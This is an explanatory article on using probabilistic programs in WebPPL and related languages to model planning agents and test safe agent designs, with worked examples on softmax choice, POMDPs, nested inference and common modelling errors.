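# Probabilistic programming for prototyping and analysing safe agent designs

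## What a probabilistic program is, and why safety researchers write agents as one

A probabilistic program is a computer program that makes random choices, so two runs may return different results. Over many runs the results settle into steady proportions, so the program defines a probability distribution. Staton (2025), in *Probabilistic Programming and Machine Learning*, describes the field as "writing statistical models by writing programs", and his examples include models of Covid-19 and of the Large Hadron Collider. A probabilistic programming language (PPL) has built-in tools for making random choices and stating facts that a run must fit, along with general methods for working out what follows from those facts.

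In AI safety, the program usually describes an agent, meaning anything that has a goal and some beliefs and picks actions. A researcher writes the agent, its surroundings and its likely mistakes as one short program. The researcher can then run the program forwards to predict what the agent will do, or backwards from observed behaviour to estimate the agent's goal or beliefs.

### Coins, conditions and factors

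In WebPPL, a small PPL built on JavaScript, `flip(0.5)` tosses a fair coin. This program tosses three coins, keeps only the runs with exactly two heads, and returns the first coin:

```
Infer({ model() {
  var first = flip(0.5);
  var second = flip(0.5);
  var third = flip(0.5);
  condition(first + second + third === 2);
  return first;
}})
```

Three coins can land in eight ways, each with probability 1/8. The `condition` line discards five of them and leaves heads-heads-tails, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads. Conditioning also rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, so each of these outcomes now has probability 1/3. The first coin shows heads in two of the three, so its probability of heads has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. `Infer` does this calculation, which is an application of Bayes' rule, so the programmer doesn't have to write it out. It takes a random procedure and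 returns the possible results with their probabilities.

A condition removes every run that fails it. The statement `factor(x)` instead reweights runs without removing any. It adds x to the logarithm of a run's weight, which multiplies the weight by e^x. If `factor(first + second + third)` replaces the condition in the program above, all eight runs remain, runs with more heads get more weight, and the first coin comes up heads with probability e/(1 + e), about 0.73.

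The effect is stronger when the numbers grow faster:

```
Infer({ model() {
  var n = uniformDraw([0, 1, 2]);
  factor(n * n);
  return n;
}})
```

Without the factor, each value of n has probability 1/3. With it, the values 0, 1 and 2 get weights e^0 = 1, e^1 ≈ 2.72 and e^4 ≈ 54.60. Dividing by their sum gives P(2) = e^4/(1 + e + e^4) ≈ 0.936, P(1) ≈ 0.047 and P(0) ≈ 0.017. If n stood for an action and the factor for how well that action is likely to turn out, the same two lines would be a decision rule that usually picks a good action but can still pick a bad one. Researchers call this softmax choice, and most of the agents in this literature use it.

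A program's meaning is separate from the method the computer uses to find the answer. Enumeration goes through every possible run and adds up the weights. It is exact, but each extra coin doubles the number of runs, so twenty coins produce more than a million. It also fails when a program draws from a continuous distribution such as a bell curve, which readers can confirm by adding one line to the example in the online tutorial *Prologue*. Sampling methods estimate the answer by generating a limited number of runs, favouring those that fit the stated facts, and counting how often each result occurs.

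The crudest sampler is guess-and-check, which runs the program, tests the condition, and starts again if the test fails. On average it needs 8/3 attempts for the three coins and a million for a condition with a one-in-a-million chance of being true. Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum, in *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*, still give this method a central place because it works for any condition that a program can test. They also state a theorem that any distribution a computer can calculate has a probabilistic program that represents it. A modeller is therefore much more likely to run out of computing time than to meet an agent that the language cannot express.

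### States, actions and policies

One of the first agents written in this style played a "red-light" game. Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues (2012) used it to demonstrate their new language in *Church*, a paper they first presented in 2008. The example contains nearly all the vocabulary that an agent model needs.

A *state* is everything about the current situation that affects what happens next. In the game, this is the colour of the light and the player's position, a whole number. An *action* is something the player can do, here "go" or "stop". A *transition function* gives the probability of each next state. Going moves the player one step forward, except that going on red sends the player back to 0 with probability 0.7. *Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is. This player gets its reward for being past position 5 when the game ends, and the game ends with probability 0.2 at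 each step. States, actions, transitions and utility together make up a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

Goodman and colleagues wrote a program that picks actions at random, plays the game to its end, conditions on the reward having arrived, and reports how probable each first action has become. It uses this method, called planning as inference, instead of a search for the best move. The resulting player runs red lights fairly often near position 0, where it has little to lose. It cheats less as it approaches the line, and much less once it is past the line and has nothing to gain by moving. This pattern follows from the goal and the penalty, without any rule about when to be careful. Goodman and colleagues noted that the player's choices stay fairly random even at extreme positions.

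A *policy* assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. Unlike an everyday plan, it also covers states that the agent tries never to enter. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2016), an online book whose code runs in the reader's browser, illustrates this with a hiker called Alice. She can walk to a peak worth 10 along the edge of a steep hill, where a fall is worth −10, or take a longer route. When the ground is wet and each step has a 10% chance of going sideways, she takes the longer route. A recording of her walk would usually show only that route, but the program has also computed what she would do on the edge, and Evans and colleagues find this out by starting her there. This is very useful for safety work because the situations of most interest are often ones that a competent agent rarely enters.

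Alice knows where she is, but in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent does not see the state and has to infer it from observations. For example, the red-light player might be in fog and read the colour correctly only 80% of the time. If red and green were equally likely beforehand, a player that reads the light as red should be 80% confident that it is red. That confidence is the agent's *belief*, a probability distribution over states, which it updates by conditioning, as in the coin example. The agent may also act only to gain information, such as by stopping for one turn to look again. Roboticists use POMDPs widely, and *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (2025) cites work on self-driving cars that must guess other road users' intentions and on robots handling objects in clutter.

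In both kinds of model, the agent knows what each action does in each state, though it may not know which state it is in. In reinforcement learning, the agent starts without knowing the transition function or the rewards and has to learn from the results of its actions. Lecture notes from MIT treat this uncertainty as one more belief to update, as a probabilistic programmer would. An important difference is that the neural networks companies train by reinforcement learning contain no such explicit belief.

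### What makes a design safe, and how to test one

Suppose the people who built the red-light player wanted it to obey the lights, but gave it a goal that mentions only the finishing line. The player then runs a red light whenever the odds are good enough, which is correct according to that goal. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, reports that the organisers of a 2016 workshop on specifying preferences called this the problem of wanting code to "do what I mean, not what I said". They expected it to get harder as systems find less obvious ways to reach a goal.

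A safe agent design is a decision procedure meant to behave acceptably even when its goal is wrong or uncertain. A plain maximiser does not meet this definition, because its behaviour is only as good as its utility function. One alternative is an agent that aims for a target and stops when it reaches it. Another is an assistant that remains unsure what its user wants, and so has a reason to check.

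A proposal like that needs to be prototyped, which means building the design in a small world to see whether it does what its proposers claim, and analysed, which means looking for the assumptions under which it fails. The red-light game is small enough to do both by hand. Suppose the player is at position 5, the light is red and one move is left. If the player goes, it wins 1 point unless the referee catches it, which happens with probability 0.7. Being sent back doesn't affect the score on the last move, so going earns an average of 0.3 points. Stopping earns 0, so a player that maximises its expected score goes.

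Suppose we try to repair this by charging the player 0.5 for every red light it runs, caught or not. Running the light is then worth 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the player stops and the prototype works as claimed. To analyse the repair, we vary d, the probability that the referee catches a cheat, which the prototype fixed at 0.7. Running the light is worth (1 − d) − 0.5, so the charge fails to deter the player whenever d is below one half. If the referee catches only one cheat in ten, for example, the player runs the light for an expected gain of 0.4. No number of successful runs at d = 0.7 would have revealed that the charge depends on a strict referee.

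### From Church to the online book

The tools for this came from cognitive science and machine learning. In 2008 most researchers still wrote the inference code for each new probabilistic model by hand, and Church was one of several languages designed to automate this. It adds two main procedures to a dialect of Lisp: `eval` runs a program, and `query` runs it subject to a condition. Because `query` is an ordinary procedure, a programmer can place one query inside another. Near the end of their paper, Goodman and colleagues noted that this could represent one agent reasoning about another, which matters a great deal for machines that have to work out what people want. They also acknowledged that Church was not yet efficient enough for typical machine-learning applications.

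Goodman and Stuhlmüller followed in 2014 with WebPPL. It takes JavaScript, removes loops and reassignable variables, and adds random choice and inference, so that a model can run inside a web page. (Its development has since stopped, though the old examples still run.)

The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* awarded $6.5 million to 37 researchers, including Owain Evans at Oxford, whose project "Inferring Human Values" had a recommended grant of $227,212. Existing algorithms could infer people's preferences from their choices, but they assumed that people choose optimally. People plan worse routes than Google Maps does, put off work they mean to do, and act on impulse. An algorithm that ignores this will infer a preference from what is only a bad habit. The project therefore needed models of flawed planners in which one flaw could easily be swapped for another, and these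 could be written as short programs. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, by Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman, also gave the long-term motive that systems that understand human preferences better can give more help with high-stakes decisions in unfamiliar circumstances.

Evans began the online book in spring 2016, with Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan as co-authors. They wrote it partly to document the project's software and partly to recruit. Kumar records that the team wanted readers who knew mathematics and programming but no AI, because they had what they called anecdotal evidence that such material draws people into safety research. FHI, the Oxford institute where Evans worked, announced the book as a way to teach richer models of human planning, including biases and bounded rationality. So the agents in this founding text were first meant as models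 of people. Prototyping safer machines is a second use for the same programs, and evidence that the method suits one use is not necessarily evidence that it suits the other.

Interest in probabilistic programming for AI safety has continued even as WebPPL has faded. HKUST's *Guest Details* for a talk by Staton list two grants from ARIA, a British research funder, including one for synthesising "world models for safe AI".

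### Three claims to test

Advocates of the method can point to its transparency. In the red-light program, the finishing line, the referee's vigilance and the player's options each have their own line of code, so a critic can find the exact assumption they dislike. But someone who can read every line may still not know what the program implies. Agents that plan have to simulate their own future choices, and Evans and colleagues point out that this simulation matches the real world only in the simplest case. The code for an agent that mispredicts its own future choices can look almost identical to the code for one that predicts them correctly.

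Writing agents as probabilistic programs also saves researchers time. A PPL supplies the inference, so a new agent needs no new algorithm, and adding the penalty for running red lights only meant subtracting one number. But Evans and colleagues warn that the time needed to solve even the simplest POMDPs grows exponentially, or worse, with the size of the problem, so running a model can take longer than the time saved in writing it.

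The most contested claim is that what a researcher learns from a forty-line agent carries over to the systems that companies train. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns to act because training rewards some of its behaviour, and the agents that companies now build from language models are also trained. Neither has a line of code that states its utility, so a researcher can't edit the utility as in the red-light example. The small program shows that the charge fails against a lax referee *if* the player maximises expected utility. Whether a trained network would behave enough like that player for the warning to apply depends on the effects of training, which the program does not model.

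## Writing a planning agent as a program

An agent program needs a world, a goal and a rule for choosing. The online book *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* introduces all three through a man called Tom, who is deciding where to eat. The Italian restaurant serves a bad meal with probability 0.2, a good one with probability 0.6 and a spectacular one with probability 0.2. The French restaurant is steadier, at 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. A bad meal is worth −10 to Tom, a good one 6 and a spectacular one 8. With small changes, the book's program looks like this:

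```
var transition = function(restaurant) {
  var odds = {
    italian: [0.2, 0.6, 0.2],
    french: [0.05, 0.9, 0.05]
  };
  return categorical(odds[restaurant], ['bad', 'good', 'spectacular']);
};
var utility = function(meal) {
  var table = { bad: -10, good: 6, spectacular: 8 };
  return table[meal];
};
var expectedUtility = function(restaurant) {
  return expectation(Infer({ model() {
    return utility(transition(restaurant));
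  }}));
};
```

`transition` represents the world by taking Tom's action and drawing a meal, and `utility` represents his goal. `expectedUtility` averages the utility over the meals a restaurant might serve, which gives 0.2 × (−10) + 0.6 × 6 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2 for the Italian and 5.3 for the French. The Italian restaurant is four times as likely as the French to serve either a spectacular meal or a bad one, but a spectacular meal is only 2 points better than a good one.

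The program still lacks a decision rule. The simplest is maximisation, which takes one line and picks the French restaurant every time:

```
argMax(expectedUtility, ['italian', 'french'])
```

### The same choice as an inference

Planning as inference, which the red-light player also used, instead conditions on the desired outcome and infers the action. The book first applies it to a simpler version of Tom who cares only about pizza, which only the Italian restaurant serves. Conditioning on pizza removes every run in which he went to the French restaurant, so the Italian restaurant gets probability 1.

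This breaks down once the meals are uncertain. If the program conditions on a spectacular meal, the Italian restaurant comes out at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.05) = 80%, although it is worse on average. If it conditions on any meal that isn't bad, the French restaurant wins, but only with 0.95/(0.95 + 0.8) = 54%. A condition registers only whether a meal passed some test, while Tom's preferences have sizes. A `factor` statement takes a number, so it can carry the sizes:

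```
Infer({ model() {
  var restaurant = uniformDraw(['italian', 'french']);
  factor(alpha * expectedUtility(restaurant));
  return restaurant;
}})
```

With alpha at 1, the Italian restaurant gets weight e^3.2 ≈ 24.5 and the French one e^5.3 ≈ 200.3, so Tom eats French with probability 200.3/224.9, or about 89%. This is softmax choice, which Evans and colleagues write as C(a; s) ∝ e^(α·EU), where C is the probability of choosing action a in state s and EU is the action's expected utility. At alpha = 0 Tom chooses at random. At alpha = 2 he eats French 98.5% of the time, and as alpha grows the program approaches `argMax`. The program has to average over meals before applying the factor, because applying a factor to each meal's utility would define a different agent, as the next section explains.

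In *What type of inference is planning?*, Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) found that researchers use the phrase "planning as inference" for several distinct calculations. Some look for the single most probable combination of actions and outcomes, and others add up probability over all the outcomes. The paper showed that these standard versions suit only worlds with little randomness, and that planning in a random world is a distinct type of inference. Tom's two dinners are a small example, since conditioning on success works for the pizza but fails for the variable meals.

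The `uniformDraw` line also determines which actions the agent can take. If a designer leaves an action off the list, the agent will never take it, however high its utility. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) uses the starting distribution over actions in the same way, to encode which ones are admissible, and puts the goal into a separate distribution over the histories the agent would prefer. But the list can change behaviour by accident. If a second, identical Italian restaurant opens, the list has two Italian entries, each with weight 24.5. Tom's probability of eating French then drops from 89% to 80%, whereas a maximiser's choice would not change.

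A fully rational Tom would never eat Italian, and the book treats the remaining 11% as error. Softmax is a simple model of imperfect human choice, and the book advises setting alpha high for an agent that is supposed to be optimal. Tolpin and Dobkin (2021), in *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar*, object that the behaviour counts as a mistake only because it fails to maximise rewards the modeller made up. Someone who eats scrambled eggs on 60% of mornings and porridge on the others may be doing what he likes, and would be less happy with eggs every day. Tolpin and Dobkin treat the choice probabilities as the preference itself and rewards as an indirect way of encoding it.

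Both readings predict that Tom chooses the French restaurant 89% of the time, but they imply different ways to help him. An assistant that treats the other 11% of his choices as mistakes would send him to the French restaurant every night, while one that treats them as a matter of taste would not interfere. This is less of a problem when the program describes a machine, because the designer added the noise and knows its purpose.

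### From one choice to a sequence

Most plans take several steps, and the value of the first step depends on what the agent does afterwards. The book's smallest example is an agent on a number line. It starts at 0 and acts four times. Each time, it can move left, stay or move right, and it gets utility 1 whenever it acts from position 3.

```
var moves = [-1, 0, 1];

var act = function(state, timeLeft) {
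  return Infer({ model() {
    var action = uniformDraw(moves);
    factor(alpha * expectedUtility(state, action, timeLeft));
    return action;
  }});
};

var expectedUtility = function(state, action, timeLeft) {
  return expectation(Infer({ model() {
    var u = utility(state, action);
    if (timeLeft === 1) {
      return u;
    } else {
      var nextState = transition(state, action);
      var nextMove = sample(act(nextState, timeLeft - 1));
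      return u + expectedUtility(nextState, nextMove, timeLeft - 1);
    }
  }}));
};
```

`act` is Tom's softmax rule with a count of the remaining steps added. The new part is in `expectedUtility`, which calls `act` to predict the agent's next action. To choose that action, `act` calls `expectedUtility` with one step fewer, and the two functions keep calling each other until no steps remain. The expected utility of action a in state s is U(s, a) plus the average expected utility of the next action in the next state.

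The numbers are easiest to follow backward from the last action. With one action left at position 3, the agent gets 1 whatever it does. With two left at position 2, moving right leads to that 1 and the other moves lead to 0. The same is true with three left at position 1 and four left at position 0, so the agent has to move right three times in a row to get the 1. With alpha at 100, as in the book, it almost always does.

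With alpha at 1, the agent reaches position 3 in time on only about 11% of runs. At position 2 it moves right with probability e/(e + 2), or 58%. Moving right from position 1 is therefore worth only 0.58, and the agent does it 47% of the time. From the start, moving right is worth 0.47 × 0.58 = 0.27, so the agent does it only 40% of the time, against 33% for a random walker. The agent correctly predicts its later errors, so it has less reason to get the early steps right. The alpha that gave Tom a sensible 89% makes this agent's choices far too noisy, so a designer who tunes alpha on single choices should check it again on sequences.

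There is more than one way to extend softmax choice to sequences. Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, assigns probabilities to whole policies, weighting each by the exponential of its expected total reward. In one of his examples, an agent can either take a prize worth 1 and finish, or wait. Waiting earns nothing and is equally likely to end the game or return the agent to the same choice. Tolpin's agent settles on one policy, always taking or always waiting. Always waiting earns 0, so the agent takes the prize with probability e/(e + 1), about 0.73. With the book's recursion and no time limit, waiting is worth about 0.39, because the agent will probably take the prize if it gets another chance, so it takes the prize immediately with probability 0.65. A common reinforcement learning method, which adds a reward for keeping choices random, gives 0.55. The same verbal description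 could easily fit all three agents, but code has to specify which one is meant.

### Caching, and what the program computes

As written, the number-line program repeats a lot of work. An agent can be back at 0 after two steps by staying twice, by going left and then right, or by going right and then left. The program plans the rest of the journey separately for each of these routes. Over ten steps, it goes through 3^10 = 59,049 action sequences, but the agent only ever has to choose at 100 different combinations of position and time left.

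Wrapping both functions in `dp.cache` fixes this by storing each result and reusing it when the function is called again with the same inputs. The running time then grows polynomially in the number of states and the time horizon, instead of exponentially. Caching `act` is safe because it returns a distribution over actions, which is always the same for the same inputs. Caching `simulate`, which draws one random journey, would make it return its first draw every time it is called with the same inputs.

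Since `act` accepts any state, the program defines a whole policy. For Alice, the book's hiker, that means a choice for every open square of this map:

```
.  .  .  .  .
.  #  .  .  .
.  #  W  #  E
A  .  .  .  .
H  H  H  H  H
```

A marks Alice's start and # marks impassable squares. The East peak is worth 10, the West peak is worth 1, and any hill square (H) is worth −10. Each step subtracts 0.1. On dry ground, Alice moves right, along the edge, and reaches the East peak in five steps. The book then raises the probability of slipping sideways from 0 to 0.1, and her first move changes from right to up, the start of a nine-step route around the top.

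A rough calculation shows why. If half of all slips go downhill, each of the four steps along the edge carries a 5% chance of a fall, which adds up to nearly one in five. A fall turns +10 into −10, so the edge lowers her expected score by about 3.7 points, while the detour's four extra steps lower it by 0.4. By the same arithmetic, the detour becomes the better route once she slips on more than about one step in a hundred. She changed route after a single edit, to one probability inside `transition`.

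The book's code can also print the expected utility of every direction in every square along her path, which shows how close she came to taking the edge. A design that avoids a danger by 3 points of expected utility differs from one that avoids it by 0.03, even if both always take the safe route.

Slipping and softmax choice both make Alice's path vary, but the environment causes slips, and they happen equally often whatever is at stake. Softmax errors come from how the agent chooses, and the worse an option is, the less often the agent picks it. With alpha at 1 and two options, an agent picks one that is 2.1 points worse 11% of the time, as Tom does, but picks one that is 20 points worse about twice in a billion choices. Softmax is therefore a poor model for an agent that might make a disastrous mistake as easily as a trivial one.

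### Planning with a hidden state

Alice knows where she is and what each square is worth. To turn an MDP like hers into a POMDP, the definition in *9.5 Decision Processes*, from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, adds a set of possible observations and a probability distribution over starting states. The program needs a function `look`, which draws an observation of a state, and a function that updates the agent's belief:

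```
var updateBelief = function(belief, action, seen) {
  return Infer({ model() {
    var nextState = transition(sample(belief), action);
    condition(look(nextState) === seen);
    return nextState;
  }});
};
```

This is Bayes' rule, written as the coin example was. The program draws a state from the old belief, moves it forward, and keeps only the runs in which the agent would have seen what it did see. In `act`, the word `belief` replaces `state` and nothing else changes. `expectedUtility` changes more:

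```
var expectedUtility = function(belief, action, timeLeft) {
  return expectation(Infer({ model() {
    var state = sample(belief);
    var u = utility(state, action);
    if (timeLeft === 1) {
      return u;
    } else {
      var nextState = transition(state, action);
      var nextBelief = updateBelief(belief, action, look(nextState));
      var nextMove = sample(act(nextBelief, timeLeft - 1));
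      return u + expectedUtility(nextBelief, nextMove, timeLeft - 1);
    }
  }}));
};
```

The `nextBelief` line makes the agent account for its future beliefs when it plans. For each state it might be in, the agent works out what it would observe next, how that observation would change its beliefs, and what it would then do.

In one of the book's examples, an agent chooses repeatedly between two options. The first always gives chocolate. The second gives either champagne every time or nothing every time, and the agent assigns champagne a probability of 0.3. Champagne has a utility of 20, and we can assume chocolate has a utility of 10. With one turn left, chocolate is better because the second option has an expected utility of only 6. With ten turns left, always choosing chocolate gives a total of 100. If the agent tries the second option first, it has a 0.3 probability of getting 200.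 Otherwise, it gets nothing on the first turn and chocolate on the other nine, for a total of 90. The expected total is 60 + 63 = 123, so the agent explores even though its utility function gives no reward for learning itself.

The program can calculate how much noisy information is worth to the agent. Suppose that on the last turn the agent can first ask a bystander who is right 80% of the time. If the bystander says champagne, the agent's belief rises from 0.3 to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14) = 63%, and the unknown option is worth 12.6 points, more than the chocolate. If the bystander says nothing is there, the belief falls to about 10% and the agent takes the chocolate. The bystander says champagne 38% of the time, so asking raises the agent's average score from 10 to 11. The agent should therefore ask only if doing so takes no more than 1 point off its score. The same calculation would apply to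 a machine that can ask its user a question before acting.

Tolpin and Dobkin note that, for a Bayesian modeller, the only difference between an MDP and a POMDP is that the state becomes an unobserved variable. The short edit that turns the MDP program into a POMDP program supports their point. However, the new program takes much longer to run, because an agent can hold far more beliefs than there are states, so the choice of inference method becomes important.

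### Swapping the parts

| Extension | What changes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| One choice to a sequence | `expectedUtility` calls `act`; both get a clock | The softmax rule in `act` |
| Dry ground to wet | One probability in `transition` | `utility`, `act`, `expectedUtility` |
| Visible state to hidden | `belief` replaces `state` in the planner; `look` and `updateBelief` are new | `transition`, `utility`, the softmax rule |

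Researchers can examine different questions about a design by changing different functions. They can edit `transition` to check whether an agent is safe only because mistakes do little harm in its environment, or `utility` if they suspect the goal is flawed. They can rewrite the few lines of `act` to try a new idea about how agents should choose actions.

Other modelling languages separate the parts too. *Probabilistic Planning by Probabilistic Programming* (Belle, 2018) describes two that grew out of logic programming. In HYPE, one rule determines where an object ends up after a move, another specifies what a sensor reports about the object's position, and a third assigns the reward. ALLEGRO has a single move action with separate arguments for the intended and actual distances, which would express Alice's slips directly. Tolpin and Dobkin complain that the textbook definition of an MDP instead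 combines the agent, its surroundings, its goal and a computational convenience in one list of symbols.

Complete separation is hard. In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) observe that every existing model of an agent in a maze also encodes the fact that walls are solid, which is knowledge about mazes rather than minds. Their language, memo, has built-in words for the agent, such as "knows", "wants" and "chooses", and leaves facts about the world to be supplied from outside.

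In the WebPPL programs, the goal and the decision rule remain linked, because doubling every utility has the same effect as doubling alpha. If Tom's meals were worth −20, 12 and 16, he would eat French 98.5% of the time. The scale of the utilities affects a softmax agent's behaviour, though not a maximiser's, so a designer who adds a large new penalty to `utility` may also need to reconsider alpha.

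The program also ties the agent's model of the world to the world itself. `simulate` calls `transition` to determine what happens, and `expectedUtility` calls the same function to determine what the agent expects, so the agent is right about its world by construction. To study an agent that is wrong, the researcher has to write a second version of `transition` for the planner. If Alice plans with a slip probability of 0 while the simulator uses 0.1, she sets off along the edge in the rain and falls on nearly one hike in five.

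## Checking that the program describes the agent you meant

Alice's false belief about the rain was deliberate, but a modeller can also give an agent false beliefs or impossible powers by accident. A PPL will still run the program without an error, because any code that defines a probability distribution is a valid program. The agent it describes may not be the one the modeller had in mind.

### A factor in the wrong place

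Tom's program averages the utility of the meals at each restaurant and then applies a factor to the average. A shorter version looks just as reasonable. It draws one meal and applies the factor to that meal's utility:

```
Infer({ model() {
  var restaurant = uniformDraw(['italian', 'french']);
  var meal = transition(restaurant);
  factor(alpha * utility(meal));
  return restaurant;
}})
```

With alpha at 1, a run that ends in a bad meal gets weight e^−10 ≈ 0.00005, a good meal gets e^6 ≈ 403 and a spectacular one e^8 ≈ 2,981. `Infer` multiplies each weight by the probability of the meal and adds up the results for each restaurant:

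- Italian: 0.2 × 0.00005 + 0.6 × 403 + 0.2 × 2,981 ≈ 838
- French: 0.05 × 0.00005 + 0.9 × 403 + 0.05 × 2,981 ≈ 512

Tom now eats Italian with probability 838/1,350, or 62%, compared with 11% in the correct program. Bad meals have almost no effect on the sums. If a bad meal were worth −1,000 instead of −10, the Italian restaurant's true average would fall to about −195, but Tom would still go there 62% of the time.

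Raising alpha, which should make Tom more rational, makes this worse. At alpha = 2 he eats Italian 76% of the time, and as alpha grows the figure approaches 80%, the program's result when it conditioned on a spectacular meal. This happens because at high alpha only the best outcome has any noticeable weight.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derives the same problem for sequences of actions. He gives each step a yes-or-no variable for whether the step is optimal, makes "yes" more probable as the reward rises, and conditions on "yes" at every step. Exact inference then values an action at its immediate reward plus log E[e^V], where V is the value of the next state and E is an average over possible next states. The usual formula is the reward plus E[V]. An excellent but unlikely next state can dominate the first formula even when the likely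 ones are terrible, so the agent seeks out risk.

This happens because conditioning on success changes the probability of everything in a run, including things outside the agent's control. In Tom's faulty program, the probability of a spectacular meal at the Italian restaurant is 596/838, or 71%, although the kitchen produces one only 20% of the time. Levine describes this as an agent that assumes it has some control over how the world responds. His correction keeps the world's probabilities fixed and lets only the policy change, which restores the ordinary average. The inner `expectation` in Tom's original program does the same. For agents that must still learn how their world works, *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) finds a further shortcoming in Levine's framing. It reinterprets K-learning, which O'Donoghue published in 2018, as a modification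 that fixes that shortcoming.

The mistake could easily reverse a conclusion about safety. By the rough arithmetic used earlier for Alice, the danger of falling lowers the value of the edge route by 3.7 points, while taking the detour loses only 0.4. With a misplaced factor, the edge route is worth log(0.81 × e^10 + 0.19 × e^−10) ≈ 9.8 before the penalty for walking, compared with 10 without the danger. The danger now lowers the route's value by only 0.2 points, so Alice prefers the edge.

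The rule Tolpin and Dobkin examine puts the *expected* reward inside the exponential, though they question why an agent should choose by exponentials at all. Their interpretation of rewards helps explain why this placement matters. If someone goes to the first of two bars 55% of the time, Tolpin and Dobkin would write this as a reward difference of log(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2. The exponential converts such differences back into the odds of a choice, but Tom doesn't choose how well the kitchen cooks. Applying the factor to the meal multiplies the odds of a spectacular meal over a good one by e^2 ≈ 7.4, as if the cooks were also trying to please him. The shorter program could reasonably describe a gambler who cares mainly about the best case, but Tom's utilities weren't meant to describe such a person.

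### Zoe looks for Ali

The same slip can give an agent impossible knowledge of another person. In an example from Chandra and colleagues, Zoe wants to meet Ali but doesn't know which bar he will visit. Suppose there are two bars, Ali goes to the first with probability 0.55, and meeting him is worth 10 to Zoe. A modeller might write:

```
Infer({ model() {
  var ali = categorical([0.55, 0.45], ['first', 'second']);
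  var zoe = uniformDraw(['first', 'second']);
  factor(zoe === ali ? 10 : 0);
  return zoe === ali;
}})
```

Runs in which they meet get weight e^10 ≈ 22,026 and the others get weight 1, so the program puts the chance of meeting above 99.9%. But Zoe's best possible chance is 55%, which she would get by always going to the first bar. If the last line returned `zoe` instead, the program would put her at the first bar 55% of the time, and the error would be easy to miss.

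The correct program works out the chance of meeting Ali at each bar before it applies the factor:

```
var ali = function() {
  return categorical([0.55, 0.45], ['first', 'second']);
};
var chanceOfMeeting = function(bar) {
  return expectation(Infer({ model() {
    return ali() === bar ? 1 : 0;
  }}));
};
Infer({ model() {
  var zoe = uniformDraw(['first', 'second']);
  factor(10 * chanceOfMeeting(zoe));
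  return zoe === ali();
}})
```

The first bar has an expected utility of 5.5 and the second 4.5, so Zoe goes to the first with probability e^5.5/(e^5.5 + e^4.5), or 73%. Her chance of meeting Ali is 0.73 × 0.55 + 0.27 × 0.45, or 52%.

This program has one `Infer` inside another, which is called nested inference. The textbook chapter *Inference about inference* introduces it with a machine that tests widgets and releases only those above a quality threshold. An observer gives a threshold of 0.5 a probability of 0.4 and divides the rest among 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. The observer then sees the machine release widgets of quality 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The inner inference finds which widgets come out for a given threshold, and the outer one finds which threshold best explains the three widgets.

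Suppose the machine makes ten qualities, from 0.1 to 1.0, equally often. A threshold of 0.5 lets five through, so each accounts for a fifth of the output, while a threshold of 0.3 lets seven through. The three observed widgets therefore have probability 1/125 under the first threshold and 1/343 under the second. The observer's confidence that the threshold is 0.5 then rises from 40% to 72%. If a programmer puts all the draws and conditions into a single `Infer`, the answer is 57%, because the widget probabilities are no longer rescaled separately for each threshold. 57% would be correct if the first three widgets the machine made had all happened to pass, but not if the machine had been discarding widgets that failed.

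Nesting alone doesn't prevent the error with Zoe. In *Theories of Mind as Languages of Thought for Thought about Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and Tenenbaum give a version in which Zoe wants to avoid Ali. Their program completes a separate inference about Ali, draws his bar from the result, and conditions on Zoe's bar being different. It returns an equally impossible 0% chance of meeting. The widget observer can condition on individual widgets because they have already come out of the machine. Zoe hasn't seen Ali yet, so her inference should use only an average over where he might be.

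Tolpin and Dobkin find the same error in the online book's example of two friends who each prefer the first bar 55% of the time. Conditioning on a meeting raises one friend's probability of going to the first bar to 0.55²/(0.55² + 0.45²), or about 60%. In Evans and colleagues' approach, this counts as better coordination, but Tolpin and Dobkin point out that someone who only wants to meet a friend should always go to the bar the friend prefers.

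A program for planning searches takes a similar shortcut. *Nested Reasoning About Autonomous Agents Using Probabilistic Programs* (Seaman, van de Meent and Wingate, 2018) models a chaser who searches a map of Bremen for a runner trying to stay out of sight. The chaser imagines several routes the runner might take. For each possible search path, the program takes the exponential of the time the runner would be in view on each route, then averages the results. It could instead have averaged the times first and then taken the exponential.

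Suppose one street offers 3 moments of viewing for certain, and another offers 10 moments with probability 0.1 and none otherwise. The first street is better on average, by 3 to 1. But with alpha at 1, the weights are e^3 ≈ 20 and 0.1 × e^10 + 0.9 ≈ 2,204, so the chaser picks the second street 99% of the time. Seaman and colleagues explain that averaging the reward first would be a different calculation, so they knew which one they were using. They also report that their agents behave rationally in a range of scenarios, which suggests that watching an agent may not be enough to reveal this optimism.

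Chandra and colleagues write that even experienced programmers often make such mistakes, citing Levine's review. That review analyses a mathematical framework and doesn't count programmers' errors, so it is weak evidence about how often they occur. The published examples do show that experts make them too.

### How memo rejects the wrong program

Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning*, designed memo partly because thinking about thinking confuses programmers. (They also wanted shorter and faster models.) In memo, the search for Ali looks like this, with `habit` holding his 0.55 and 0.45:

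```
Ali: chooses(bar in Bars, wpp=habit(bar))
Zoe: thinks[
  Ali: chooses(bar in Bars, wpp=habit(bar))
]
Zoe: chooses(bar in Bars, wpp=exp(E[10 if bar == Ali.bar else 0]))
return Pr[Zoe.bar == Ali.bar]
```

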